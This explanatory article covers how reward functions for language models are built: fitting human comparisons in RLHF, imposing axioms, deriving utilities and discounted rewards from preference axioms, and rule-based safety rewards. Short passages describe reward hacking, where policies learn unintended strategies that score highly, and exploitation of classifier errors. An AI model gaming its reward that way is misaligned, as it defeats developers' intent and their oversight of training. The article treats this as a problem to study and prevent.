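# Deriving reward functions from stated axioms instead of labeled examples

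## What a reward model is and what an axiom can require of it

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Developers train an AI system, such as a chatbot, to produce responses that get high numbers, so mistakes in the reward model tend to show up in the system's behaviour. They usually fit the reward model to a large collection of human judgements about which of two responses is better. They can also state in advance requirements for the reward, called axioms, such as that it must rise when quality rises or stay the same when only the formatting changes. The term comes from mathematics by way of social choice theory, the formal study of voting, where researchers judge a voting rule by the axioms it satisfies.

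Axioms usually narrow the set of reward functions from which training picks one, and rarely replace human judgements outright. Each axiom then raises the questions of how firmly it holds once a developer has imposed it and what the narrowed set can no longer represent.

### From comparisons to a trained system

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to turn the language model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The procedure has three steps. (Ouyang and colleagues also count three, but theirs begin with a stage in which the model imitates answers written by people, and they treat comparing and fitting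 as one step.)

First, people compare responses. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

Next, developers fit a reward model *r* to the comparisons. This requires an assumption about how rewards relate to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

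$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the model gives a 73% chance that a person prefers A. A gap of 0 gives an even chance, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change these probabilities, since the formula uses only the gaps. Fitting adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of −log P(winner ≻ loser) over all comparisons. When A's reward is 1 higher, a recorded choice of A adds 0.31 to that sum and a recorded choice of B adds 1.31.

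The gap between the two rewards therefore measures how lopsided the vote was, not how much better A is. If the model can set the two rewards freely and 73 labellers in 100 choose A, the best-fitting gap is about 1, whether A is better because it avoids a misplaced comma or because it gives the correct drug dose.

Last, developers train the policy, which is the AI system itself, seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to responses. The policy should score well without drifting too far from the model it started as. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this field, write the objective as

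$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here π is the policy, x a prompt, y a response drawn from the policy, and π_base the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and a larger β allows more movement. If training found the exact optimum, each response's probability would be its starting probability multiplied by e^(βr), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. When response A's reward is 1 higher than response B's, the odds of A against B would grow by a factor of 2.7 with β = 1 and 148 with β = 5. An error in the reward that looked small at the fitting step can therefore dominate the policy.

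The largest developers still use human comparisons in this process. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's crowd workers.

### What comparisons leave out

Comparisons are expensive. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert estimates that a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, with deliveries over about six weeks, and expects developers to discard a good part of the early batches. An axiom takes a fixed amount of work to state and impose, but a developer who builds indifference to formatting into the reward doesn't have to buy thousands of comparisons to train the model to ignore formatting.

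The labels also conflict. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, after a screening test and detailed instructions. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels are noisy in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, two large public datasets, but below 4% in HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF. Labels with 48% noise would be little better than coin tosses, and such figures probably count a good deal of honest disagreement as error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. Annotators disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other, mostly because the prompts were unclear or because their tastes differed, such as on how long an answer should be.

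Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one response about as decisively on pairs that divided annotators as on pairs where they agreed. Skywork-Reward, a large published reward model, gave the response it scored higher an average 84% chance of winning where annotators agreed on a winner, and 76% where most of them had called the pair a tie.

The training data don't cover rare cases. As Halpern and colleagues point out, a reward model has to generalise to responses nobody compared, prompts nobody collected and people nobody asked. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on 33,000 prompts, mostly ordinary customer requests. A reward model still returns a number for a request unlike any in its training data, but nothing in the fitting step controls that number. An axiom that covers every input controls it at least in part, which is probably the best reason for wanting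 one.

Comparisons also record what a person chose but not why. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives on the screen, and all of them may be wrong. Suppose longer answers usually win because they are more complete. A reward for completeness and a reward for length then fit the data about equally well, and the difference appears only when the policy learns to pad its answers. *RewardExplainer* (2026) searches for the reasons behind a reward model's preferences, and it has to allow for both real improvements, such as correctness, and shortcuts, such as redundancy or a confident tone. Comparisons don't record how strong a preference is either. The vote splits evenly if everyone is indifferent between two responses, or if half the population strongly wants one and half strongly wants the other, and the fitted reward gap is 0 in both cases.

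### What an axiom can bind

An axiom may apply to the method that combines people's judgements, to the reward function it produces, or to the behaviour of the policy trained on that reward.

Pareto optimality is an axiom about the method that turns votes into rewards. It requires that if every voter prefers A to B, A gets the higher reward. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) states it for every possible collection of votes. Whether a reward function's ranking breaks the axiom depends on how people voted, so nobody can check the axiom by looking at the finished function alone.

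Monotonicity is an axiom about the reward function. Suppose a person, a classifier or a language model has given each response attribute scores, which are numbers for single qualities such as helpfulness or safety. The reward is monotone if it never falls when one of these scores rises and the others stay fixed. The definition does not involve voters, so it also applies to a reward that somebody wrote by hand.

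An axiom about the policy can limit how often something happens, for example by requiring that at most one response in ten thousand reveal a user's private data. Such a constraint applies to what the system does, whatever reward it was trained on.

Satisfying an axiom at one of these levels does not guarantee satisfying its counterpart at the next. Halpern and colleagues warn that a reward model with good aggregation properties may not produce a policy that has them, and the formula for the ideal policy shows one way this can happen. Suppose everyone prefers A to B and the reward model scores A higher by 1, but the starting model produces B ten times as often as A. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of A over B by 2.7, so the final policy still produces B nearly four times as often. A becomes more likely than B only if β is above 2.3.

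### Five strengths of guarantee

When somebody claims that a reward or a policy satisfies an axiom, the claim may have any of five strengths.

1. *True by construction.* The form of the function makes the axiom hold for every possible input, whatever the training data. Take a reward that is a weighted sum of a helpfulness score and a safety score, and write each weight as e^v, where v is the number that training adjusts. Since e^v is always positive, no training run can produce a reward that falls when the safety score rises.
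2. *Proved by a verifier.* Developers train the model without restriction, and a separate program then tries to prove that the finished model satisfies the axiom over a stated range of inputs. It may find a proof, find a counterexample or run out of time. A proof covers one set of parameters, and further training voids it.
3. *True on the comparisons used in fitting.* Ge and colleagues describe a linear program, a standard optimisation routine, that takes a list of pairs and looks for parameters with r(a) ≥ r(b) + 1 wherever a should beat b. It either finds such parameters or establishes that none exist. Pairs that are not on the list may come out either way.
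4. *True on average or with a stated probability.* If an auditor draws 3,000 pairs at random and finds no violation, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that violations affect fewer than about 0.1% of pairs drawn in the same way. A different source of pairs needs a new test, and a policy in training is a different source, because its responses keep changing.
5. *Encouraged.* Developers add a penalty for violations to the training objective, or add examples that illustrate the axiom. Violations may become much rarer, but the method supplies no bound on how many remain or how bad they are.

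The list runs roughly from strong to weak, but the order in the middle is debatable because it is hard to rank an exact result on a fixed list of comparisons against a probable result on new ones. The probable result will often be more useful, since nearly all the responses a reward model scores are ones that nobody has compared.

### What a restricted model cannot express

A guarantee by construction removes functions from the set that training can reach. An axiom therefore usually reduces the expressiveness of a class of models, which is the range of functions or rankings that the class can represent.

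A small example shows the loss. Three responses differ only in their level of detail, which is 1, 2 or 3, and the reward is that level multiplied by an adjustable weight. Of the six strict rankings of three responses, this model can produce only two, most detailed first or least detailed first. No weight ranks the middle response first. If a developer also requires that the reward never fall as detail rises, the only strict ranking left is most detailed first. No reward in this class can represent people who prefer a moderate amount of detail, however many comparisons they supply.

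Adding features lets a reward model produce more rankings, but the gain is limited. Ge and colleagues study linear rewards, which are weighted sums of any fixed number of features, and call a ranking feasible if some choice of weights produces it. For a fixed number of features, the number of feasible rankings grows only polynomially with the number of responses, while the number of all rankings grows factorially. Large neural networks can represent far more rankings, but they still need some restriction, because a model that could score each response independently would learn nothing about responses it had not seen.

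### Guarantees are relative to their inputs

Even a guarantee that holds for every input covers only how the reward uses the scores it receives, not whether those scores are accurate. For example, a reward equal to helpfulness plus twice safety is monotone in both scores. Suppose a safety classifier gives a harmless chemistry lesson 0.6 because its vocabulary looks alarming, and gives instructions for making a poison 0.9 because they are written as a story. If both responses score 0.7 for helpfulness, the lesson earns 1.9 and the poison instructions earn 2.5, so the reward favors the dangerous response while still satisfying the monotonicity axiom.

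In this example, the axiom also prevents labellers' comparisons from correcting the classifier's error. Even if labellers always prefer the chemistry lesson, no monotone function of the two scores can rank it above the recipe, because the responses have equal helpfulness scores and the recipe has the higher safety score. An unrestricted reward model that took the responses themselves as input could have learned to rank the lesson higher despite the classifier's score. The case for monotonicity therefore depends on the attribute scores being more trustworthy than the comparisons, which a developer has to establish separately.

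Other axioms have the same dependence. Halpern and colleagues describe a method which ensures that adding a near-copy of a response barely changes the learned rewards. They stress that this result is relative to a chosen numerical representation of text, which determines what counts as a near-copy. Pareto optimality takes the voters as given, even though voters who all agree can all be fooled. Ziegler and colleagues made the general point in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) that a model can fit human evaluations well even if those evaluations don't capture what people care about.

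Policy training makes inputs that the reward model scores wrongly more dangerous than their frequency suggests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how systems trained on incomplete measures learn unintended strategies that score highly. According to *Lecture 9* of the course that accompanies Lambert's textbook, optimising a learned reward typically improves the true objective at first and then worsens it. A safety classifier that errs on one response in a thousand may look adequate on a test set, but a policy that earns reward for finding such responses will produce them far more often.

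## Deriving the mathematical form of a reward from axioms about preferences

RLHF rests on the assumptions that a single number can express how good a response is and that the best policy is the one with the highest average of that number, leaving aside the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived both ideas in the 1940s from four axioms about one person's preferences. The only numbers in the axioms are probabilities. Later researchers extended the derivation to sequences of events, which matters for AI systems that act in many steps.

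### Four axioms and one number

The axioms are about lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Given a prompt, a policy is a lottery over responses because it assigns each response a probability. A ≿ B means that a person likes lottery A at least as much as lottery B, and A ~ B means that the person is indifferent between them. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

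1. *Completeness.* For all A and B, A ≿ B or B ≿ A. The person can compare any two lotteries, if only to call them equally good.
2. *Transitivity.* If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
3. *Independence.* For all A, B and C and every p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C. Adding the same chance of C to both sides never changes a preference.
4. *Continuity.* If A ≿ B ≿ C, then some p between 0 and 1 makes pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. A middling option always has a break-even gamble between the better one and the worse one.

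Independence is the least obvious of these axioms. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend it by imagining that somebody has tossed the coin and hidden the result. If the result is C, the choice between A and B makes no difference; otherwise, the person is simply choosing between A and B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, called a utility, with

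$$A \succsim B \iff u(A) \ge u(B) \qquad\text{and}\qquad u\Big(\sum_i p_i x_i\Big) = \sum_i p_i\, u(x_i)$$

Under the second equation, the utility of a lottery is the average utility of its outcomes. The function is unique up to scale and shift, so any other utility that fits the same preferences has the form au + b with a > 0.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show how to build a utility function from preferences. Suppose a user asks for a drug dose, and the designer ranks giving the correct dose first, referring the user to a pharmacist second, and giving a wrong dose last. That ranking alone doesn't determine whether a system that is sometimes wrong should answer. Let the correct dose have utility 1 and a wrong dose utility 0. By the continuity axiom, some gamble between the two is exactly as good to the designer as the referral. If that gamble has a 90% chance of the correct dose, the referral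 has utility 0.9. A policy that always answers and is right 85% of the time scores 0.85, so the designer should prefer one that always refers. At 95% accuracy, the designer should prefer the policy that answers. Using 0 and 100 as the end points would change the scores but not which policy scores higher.

A reward fitted to human comparisons generally differs from a utility derived from break-even odds. Suppose 73 labellers in 100 choose the correct dose over the referral, and 99 in 100 choose the referral over the wrong dose. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two reward gaps are about 1.0 and 4.6, which puts the referral at 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy with 85% accuracy then beats the one that always refers, even if every labeller would have insisted on 90% accuracy. The theorem supports averaging the utility derived from break-even odds, but not the log-odds of votes. Shakerinava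 and Ravanbakhsh warn that anyone maximising an expected utility must first check that it is the right kind of utility.

### From single outcomes to sequences

The four axioms are enough for a chatbot that gives one answer and gets one score. An agent that works through a long task gets rewards along the way, and it is usually trained to maximise their sum. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal, an idea known as the reward hypothesis.

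One can apply the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to sequences of events by treating each whole sequence as an outcome. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that the reward for the latest event can then be defined as the change it makes to the utility of the sequence so far. Computing that change may require remembering the entire past. A standard Markov reward depends only on the latest event, and its existence requires another axiom.

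Write e·τ for an event e followed by a sequence τ. Memorylessness requires that, for any two lotteries p and q over what comes next,

$$e\cdot p \succsim e\cdot q \iff p \succsim q$$

A person who satisfies it can ignore the past when comparing futures. The uniqueness part of the theorem then supplies the form of the reward. The numbers u(τ) and the numbers u(e·τ) represent the same preferences over continuations, so the second set must be a rescaled and shifted copy of the first:

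$$u(e\cdot\tau) = r(e) + m(e)\,u(\tau), \qquad m(e) > 0$$

If the empty sequence has utility 0, r(e) is the utility of e alone. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that this form requires fewer numbers, two per event instead of one per sequence. But the multiplier m(e) may differ between events, so this isn't yet the familiar sum of rewards.

Bowling and colleagues add an axiom called temporal γ-indifference, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, use a version in which γ is the same for every event:

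$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma}(e\cdot\tau_1) + \tfrac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\,\tau_2 \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma}(e\cdot\tau_2) + \tfrac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\,\tau_1$$

Suppose a fair coin decides between two futures, and a tedious step e has to come before one of them. When γ = 1, the axiom requires indifference about which future is delayed, even if one is far better than the other.

The recursion follows in two lines. Both sides have the same expected utility, so after multiplying by 1 + γ,

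$$u(e\cdot\tau_1) + \gamma u(\tau_2) = u(e\cdot\tau_2) + \gamma u(\tau_1)$$

$$u(e\cdot\tau_1) - \gamma u(\tau_1) = u(e\cdot\tau_2) - \gamma u(\tau_2)$$

The quantity u(e·τ) − γu(τ) is therefore the same for every continuation τ. Call it r(e), and

$$u(e\cdot\tau) = r(e) + \gamma\,u(\tau)$$

Applying this repeatedly to three events gives r(e₁) + γr(e₂) + γ²r(e₃), the discounted sum that reinforcement learning algorithms maximise. Bowling and colleagues let γ vary with the event and prove that the five axioms hold if and only if such a reward exists. The formula then covers plain totals (γ = 1 throughout), ordinary discounting (a fixed γ below 1) and tasks that end (γ = 0 at the last event).

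Pitis (2019) argues in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* that rational preferences don't need a single fixed γ. In the paper's example, an agent walks forever along one of three cliff paths and can jump down a level but never climb back. The low path is worth 100, the middle one 0 and the high one 50, and routes that change level have values of their own. These values satisfy all seven of Pitis's axioms. Yet with γ = 0.9, rewards that match the values of the high path and the routes between levels imply values of −30 for the low path and −20 for the middle one, which reverses their order. No other fixed γ below 1 works either.

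Pitis also proves that for any fixed γ below 1, some reward makes the truly best policy optimal and gives it the right value. The distortion affects only suboptimal policies. This result helps little in AI training, because trained systems are suboptimal and developers need a reward that ranks their policies correctly.

Pitis even allows multipliers above 1. Earlier theorists had ruled them out because repeatedly adding the same event to the start of a sequence would drive the sequence's utility to infinity. Pitis replies that many such sequences can never occur, such as a chess game in which White makes the same pawn move every turn, and that nobody needs preferences about them.

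### Starting from acceptable behaviour

To apply these theorems directly, a designer would have to rank every lottery over every sequence. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) requires much less information. The designer specifies a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of trajectories (fixed-length sequences of states and actions). An algorithm then finds a reward that induces these preferences or reports that none exists.

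The setting is a finite environment with known states, actions, transition probabilities, starting state s₀ and discount γ. A policy here picks one definite action in each state. Its discounted visit counts are

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = P_0(s,a) + \gamma P_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 P_2(s,a) + \cdots$$

Here P_t(s,a) is the probability that the policy, starting from s₀, takes action a in state s at step t. Let X be the list of unknown rewards, one for each state and action. The value of the policy is the sum of ρ_π(s,a)X(s,a) over all states and actions, written ρ_π·X. This is linear in the unknowns, so a linear program can search for them. For a set of acceptable policies, with g₀ any one of them, the program is

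$$\begin{aligned} \max_{X,\,\varepsilon}\ \ & \varepsilon \\ \text{subject to}\ \ & \rho_{g}\cdot X = \rho_{g_0}\cdot X && \text{for every acceptable policy } g \\ & \rho_{f}\cdot X + \varepsilon \le \rho_{g_0}\cdot X && \text{for every fringe policy } f \end{aligned}$$

The variables are the rewards X and a margin ε. The equalities make all acceptable policies equally good, and the inequalities put the others at least ε below them. If the largest possible ε is positive, the algorithm returns X. If it is 0, no reward does the job. (Doubling every reward doubles the margin, so in practice the program also needs a cap on the size of the rewards.)

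The fringe consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 1,048,576 policies, but only 30 differ from a given acceptable policy in one state. Checking the fringe is enough because any policy can be turned into an optimal one by changing one state's action at a time without losing value. If the starting policy is unacceptable and the optimal one is acceptable, this sequence must include a fringe policy. The starting policy is therefore no better than that fringe policy, which the constraints already make worse than the acceptable ones.

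The same method handles orderings with small changes. For each stated preference for policy 1 over policy 2, the designer adds the constraint ρ₁·X ≥ ρ₂·X + ε. To order trajectories, the designer replaces ρ with the discounted count of each state and action along the trajectory. Abel and colleagues also describe a looser standard, under which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one.

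All of these programs run in time polynomial in the size of the input, provided that rewards can take any value. If rewards must come from a fixed, finite set of values, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no efficient method is known and most researchers expect that none exists.

Abel and colleagues tried the method on a small grid world with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways at each step. They declared two very cautious policies acceptable. A standard learning algorithm given the program's reward quickly found one of them. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the same algorithm learned slightly different behaviour.

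The guarantee is exact, but it covers only the environments that the designer listed. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. The method also needs visit counts for every policy it compares. These are easy to compute in a grid with a dozen cells, but infeasible for a language model, whose states are all the texts it might have written so far.

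### A request that no reward per step can meet

Suppose the agent alternates between two states whatever it does, and in each it can go left or right. The designer accepts exactly two policies, "left in both" and "right in both". A Markov reward gives r(1,L), r(1,R), r(2,L) and r(2,R). If w₁ and w₂ are the discounted numbers of visits to the two states, a policy that does a in state 1 and b in state 2 has the value

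$$V(a,b) = w_1\, r(1,a) + w_2\, r(2,b)$$

Adding up the four cases gives

$$V(L,L) + V(R,R) = V(L,R) + V(R,L)$$

If both acceptable policies are optimal with value v, the values of the two mixed policies sum to 2v. Neither value can exceed v, so both equal v. The mixed policies are therefore optimal too, and the program's best margin is 0. No reward meets the looser standard either, because the two pairs have the same average value, so at least one mixed policy is as good as the worse acceptable one.

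The same thing happens when actions affect where the agent goes next, as long as it visits both states. An action is optimal in a state if its reward plus the best available future reward is as high as possible, which doesn't depend on what the agent did in other states. The optimal policies therefore form a product set, which contains every combination of the optimal actions in each state. If a reward makes both left and right optimal in each state, it makes all four combinations optimal. In the original example by Abel and colleagues, the agent must instead choose opposite actions in the two states, and they show that no choice of transition probabilities or discount lets a reward express this requirement.

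Sets of acceptable policies with no suitable reward are common, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to temporal γ-indifference. In the second state, left is better if the agent went left in the first, and right is better if it went right, so the ranking of futures depends on the past. The usual fix is to enlarge the state. If the state records the previous action, a reward of 1 for repeating it makes the two acceptable policies optimal and the mixed ones worse. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares other ways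 of stating goals. It gives an ordering of policies in a similar two-state environment that no Markov reward can induce, but reward machines can because they keep a small memory of what has happened.

The designer of a language model may accept either British or American spelling throughout a response, but not a mixture. A reward for each word that ignores the earlier words can't express this preference, but a reward model that reads the complete response can, because it treats the whole text as a single outcome.

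### Why the values stay open

The converse of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem also holds. If a function assigns a number to each response, ranking policies by their average number produces preferences that satisfy all four axioms. This is true of any such function, including a reward that gives high scores to insults instead of correct answers. Every reward model used in this way therefore satisfies the axioms automatically, and the axioms don't restrict which values it assigns.

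This limits the usefulness of a certificate of rationality. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives a computer-checked proof of the theorem in Lean 4 and proposes certificates that a learned reward satisfies the axioms. The check in its code is a placeholder that tests only whether the training set is non-empty. A complete check would confirm little more about an ordinary reward model, because the form of the function already guarantees that it satisfies the axioms.

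Abel and Ho (2026) conclude in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward value such as 7 has meaning only through the preferences it represents. In the dosing example, the axioms guaranteed that the referral had some break-even probability, but the designer had to supply its value, 90%. Even a complete set of preferences does not determine the reward's scale. In RLHF, the scale matters only together with β, the setting that controls how far the policy may move from its starting model. As Pitis (2026) points out in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, doubling every reward and halving β produces the same ideal policy. A list of acceptable policies determines the reward even less, because many different rewards usually fit it, and maximising the margin is a convention for picking one.

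### Disputes over the axioms

Completeness has had critics from the start. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) quotes and rejects the traditional defence that people do make choices in the end. Critics answer that a forced choice needn't reveal a preference. Another defence uses money pumps, which are series of trades that leave someone worse off. Suppose a person can't rank A against B, or B against A−, a slightly worse version of A. The person might swap A for B and then B for A−, and so end up with A− instead of A. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes Gustafsson's extensive version of this argument and Petersen's reply, a rule for sequential choice that protects agents with incomplete preferences. In the example, the person could avoid the loss by refusing A− after giving up A.

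The reply seems to show that completeness isn't a condition of rationality. Reward models impose it anyway, because they give each option a number and any two numbers can be compared. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) discusses an alternative that represents a person's preferences with a set of utility functions. In a simple version, the person prefers A to B only if every function in the set assigns A a higher value.

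Independence conflicts with limits on how often something may happen. Suppose a designer allows at most 1% of responses to be harmful. Policy A is harmless, and policy B is more useful but harmful 2% of the time, so the designer prefers A. Now suppose the designer must combine either A or B with a third policy, also harmless, with each policy in the pair handling half of all prompts. The mixture with B is harmful only 1% of the time, which is allowed, and it is more useful than the mixture with A, so the preference reverses. Csaba Szepesvári presented constraints as a challenge to the reward hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues reply that constrained goals can violate both Independence and Continuity, and so fall outside their account of what a goal is. This shows that the axioms and constraints can conflict, but not which to give up. Legal limits on pollution have the same structure, and few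 people would call them irrational.

RLHF also conflicts with Independence. A maximiser of expected reward would always give the highest-scoring response, while the ideal RLHF policy gives the others some probability. Pitis (2026) resolves a closely related conflict, which arises for objectives that reward randomness directly, by applying Independence only to chance events in the environment. Separate axioms govern the agent's own choices. One of them requires that the odds of choosing one option over another not depend on which other options are available. Pitis concedes that this fails for near-duplicates. If there are eleven equally good responses and ten are paraphrases of each other, the resulting policy gives those ten a combined 91% of the probability.

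Continuity fails if no gain in helpfulness can make up for even a small loss of safety. Shakerinava and colleagues show that the utility then becomes a list of numbers compared in order of priority. Transitivity can fail when several people vote, and *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) replaces the reward with a score that compares one state-action pair with another.

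Attitudes to risk can conflict with temporal γ-indifference. Suppose an agent receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. A designer who cares enough about predictability wants the total to always be 1, so the right choice depends on the first reward. Bowling and colleagues reply that the state can include the first reward, which works but makes the state larger. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, find that without such additions to the state, a single reward per step cannot express most tasks that involve several objectives, attitudes to risk, or conditions on what the agent could do as well as on what it does.

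Psychologists have also shown that people's choices regularly violate the axioms. Bowling and colleagues answer that a person can have a rational goal and pursue it badly. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it doesn't help RLHF much, because RLHF infers the reward from the choices themselves. Lambert notes that people's preferences drift over time and depend on how the options appear on screen. A reward model fitted to such choices still satisfies the four axioms, even if no labeller's preferences do.

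## Turning written rules into a reward

The axioms of rational choice do not determine which responses deserve a high reward. Developers usually specify this in a written policy, which human annotators apply when they compare responses. The comparisons capture the policy imperfectly, and the reward model trained on them captures even less of it. In one experiment at OpenAI, annotators ranked replies to users who had mentioned self-harm. Some favoured replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which does not help users in other countries. Correcting such an error often requires collecting the labels again.

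*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that avoids most of this labelling. A language model checks each response against the written rules, and its answers go directly into the reward.

### From a policy to yes-or-no questions

The policy assigns a type of response to each kind of request. A request for malware should get a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that the system can't help. A user who talks about self-harm should get a soft refusal, which acknowledges the user's feelings but gives no instructions. The system should comply with ordinary requests and with harmless ones that look dangerous, such as a request to classify a text as hate speech.

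The researchers broke this policy into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response. Examples are that it contains a short apology, that it criticises the user, or that it provides at least part of what the user asked for. They had observed that language models judge such narrow statements more accurately than they rate a response against a long policy.

Rules then sort responses into tiers according to which propositions are true. A simplified version for hard refusals has three:

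- *Ideal*: the response refuses, doesn't judge the user and doesn't comply.
- *Less good*: it refuses and doesn't comply, but it judges the user.
- *Unacceptable*: it complies.

The version that the researchers used has five tiers, including one for replies that make no sense.

A language model called the grader assesses whether each proposition is true, and the probability it assigns to "yes" becomes a feature. Each tier also gets a feature, which is the product of the probabilities that its conditions hold, rescaled so that the tier features sum to 1. Suppose the grader assigns a probability of 0.9 to a response refusing, 0.2 to it judging the user and 0.1 to it complying. The products are 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648 for ideal, 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.162 for less good and 0.1 for unacceptable. After rescaling they are 0.71, 0.18 and 0.11.

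To tune the grader, the researchers labelled the propositions by hand for 518 responses and rewrote the grader's prompts until its answers matched their labels more closely. Larger graders were much more accurate. The largest, about as big as GPT-4, was right 93.63% of the time. Graders trained with about 0.5% and 0.1% as much computation reached 74.84% and 68.05%, and the smallest reached 43.78%, which is worse than random guessing between two answers. These figures come from the same responses used for tuning, so they may slightly overstate the graders' accuracy.

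### Fitting the weights

The total reward for a response *c* to a prompt *p* is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

Here R_rm is an ordinary reward model fitted only to human comparisons of helpfulness. The φ's are the features and the w's are adjustable weights, about 20 for each type of response.

Fitting the weights requires ranked responses, which can be produced from the rules without annotators. A language model wrote four responses with specified traits for each of about 6,700 prompts. For prompts that required a hard refusal, these were an ideal refusal, two refusals with flaws such as scolding or a non sequitur, and a response with the forbidden content. Automatic filters checked that each response had the intended traits, and the rules determined their ranking.

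The weights then minimise a hinge loss over all pairs in which response *a* should outrank response *b*:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_a,\,c_b)\in D} \max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_a)\big)$$

A pair adds nothing to the loss if the better response leads by at least 1. Otherwise it adds the shortfall.

Suppose a user asks for malware, and the only two features are the probabilities that a response refuses and that it complies. A polite refusal scores 0.9 for refusing and 0.1 for complying, and working malware scores 0.1 and 0.9. The ordinary reward model measures only helpfulness, so it gives the refusal 0.5 and the malware 1.5. With both feature weights at 0, the pair's loss is 1 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 2. With weights of 1 on refusing and −1 on complying, the refusal totals 1.3 and the malware 0.7. The refusal now ranks higher, but its lead is only 0.6,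 so a loss of 0.4 remains. Weights of 1.25 and −1.25 increase the lead to 1 and reduce the loss to 0.

With so few weights, the fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop and needs only about 300 prompts for each type of response. It uses the same condition on each pair as the linear program of Ge and colleagues, but the hinge loss penalizes violations rather than forbidding them. Mu and colleagues therefore checked on held-out prompts how often a flawed response outscored the ideal one. The rules greatly reduced such errors for all three types of response.

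The evidence for the fitted reward is thus statistical. The loss usually pushes the weight on a bad trait below zero, but doesn't guarantee that it will be negative. Since every feature lies between 0 and 1, the rules can shift the total by only a limited amount, so a response that breaks them can outscore one that follows them if its helpfulness score is high enough.

### Results against human safety data

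The main experiment compared three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. One learned from helpfulness data alone, another also learned from safety comparisons by annotators who had done similar work for months, and the third used the rules. Members of the research team judged the responses to 283 requests the model should have complied with and 70 it should have refused, without knowing which version had written each response.

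| Training | Free of unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.64% | 98.13% | 95.8 |
| With human safety data | 100% | 84.70% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.27% | 97.01% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it treats them as equally important. The model with human safety data scored lower on F1 than the helpfulness-only model, which had no safety data. The model trained with the rules beat the helpfulness-only model by 1.3 points, a small margin given that each score has a standard error of 0.7 or 0.8.

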